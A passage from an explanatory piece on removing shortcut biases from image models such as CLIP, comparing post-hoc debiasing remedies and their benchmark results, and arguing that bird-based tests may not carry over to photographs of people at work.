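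*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested remedies that leave CLIP's weights unchanged. Matching UrbanCars images to phrases gave a worst-group accuracy of 0%. RoboShot, which suppresses concepts judged harmful and strengthens helpful ones, also scored 0%. Training a final layer on CLIP's features, with no special correction, gave 38.7%. CLIP's features evidently contained more information about the cars than phrase matching used.

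The 0% and the 86.4% come from different models, but wording could also contribute to such differences. Sarridis's team used phrases naming types of car, such as "sedan" and "pickup", to avoid accidentally describing the background. A phrase like "urban car" would also match a city street.

### Which remedies researchers have tried on jobs and activities

| Remedy | Tests on jobs or activities | Other tests |
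|---|---|---|
| Balancing or adding exceptions | Doctors and nurses; imSitu activities | Objects in everyday scenes |
| Adversarial removal of gender | imSitu activities | Objects in everyday scenes |
| Placing people on new backgrounds | Video activities | – |
| Group-robust training, JTT, new final layer | – | Birds, hair colour, cars |
| Splitting features | – | Objects, clothing, animals |
| Explanation-guided learning | – | Synthetic clothing images |
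| Last Layer Ensemble | – | Cars, ImageNet objects |

The blanks refer to the experiments described here, but a few newer comparisons do include activities. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, for example, uses BAR, which covers six actions, alongside birds, cars and faces. Birds and hair colour are still the usual choice. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) tests a new training method on Waterbirds, CelebA and two other standard image collections, none of them about jobs.

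Results from Waterbirds may not carry over to occupations. Every Waterbirds photograph shows the bird, so retraining can teach a network to give the bird more weight, but a photograph of a surgeon in street clothes contains nothing more reliable than the shortcut for the network to use.

Photographs of people at work contain more than two shortcuts. Suppose gender, age, clothing colour and setting each match a job 95% of the time, independently of one another. With two possible jobs and two values for each cue, group-robust training would need 32 groups, one for each combination of job and cue values. All four cues would point to the wrong job in about six photographs per million, so a collection of 160,000 would contain about one such photograph.
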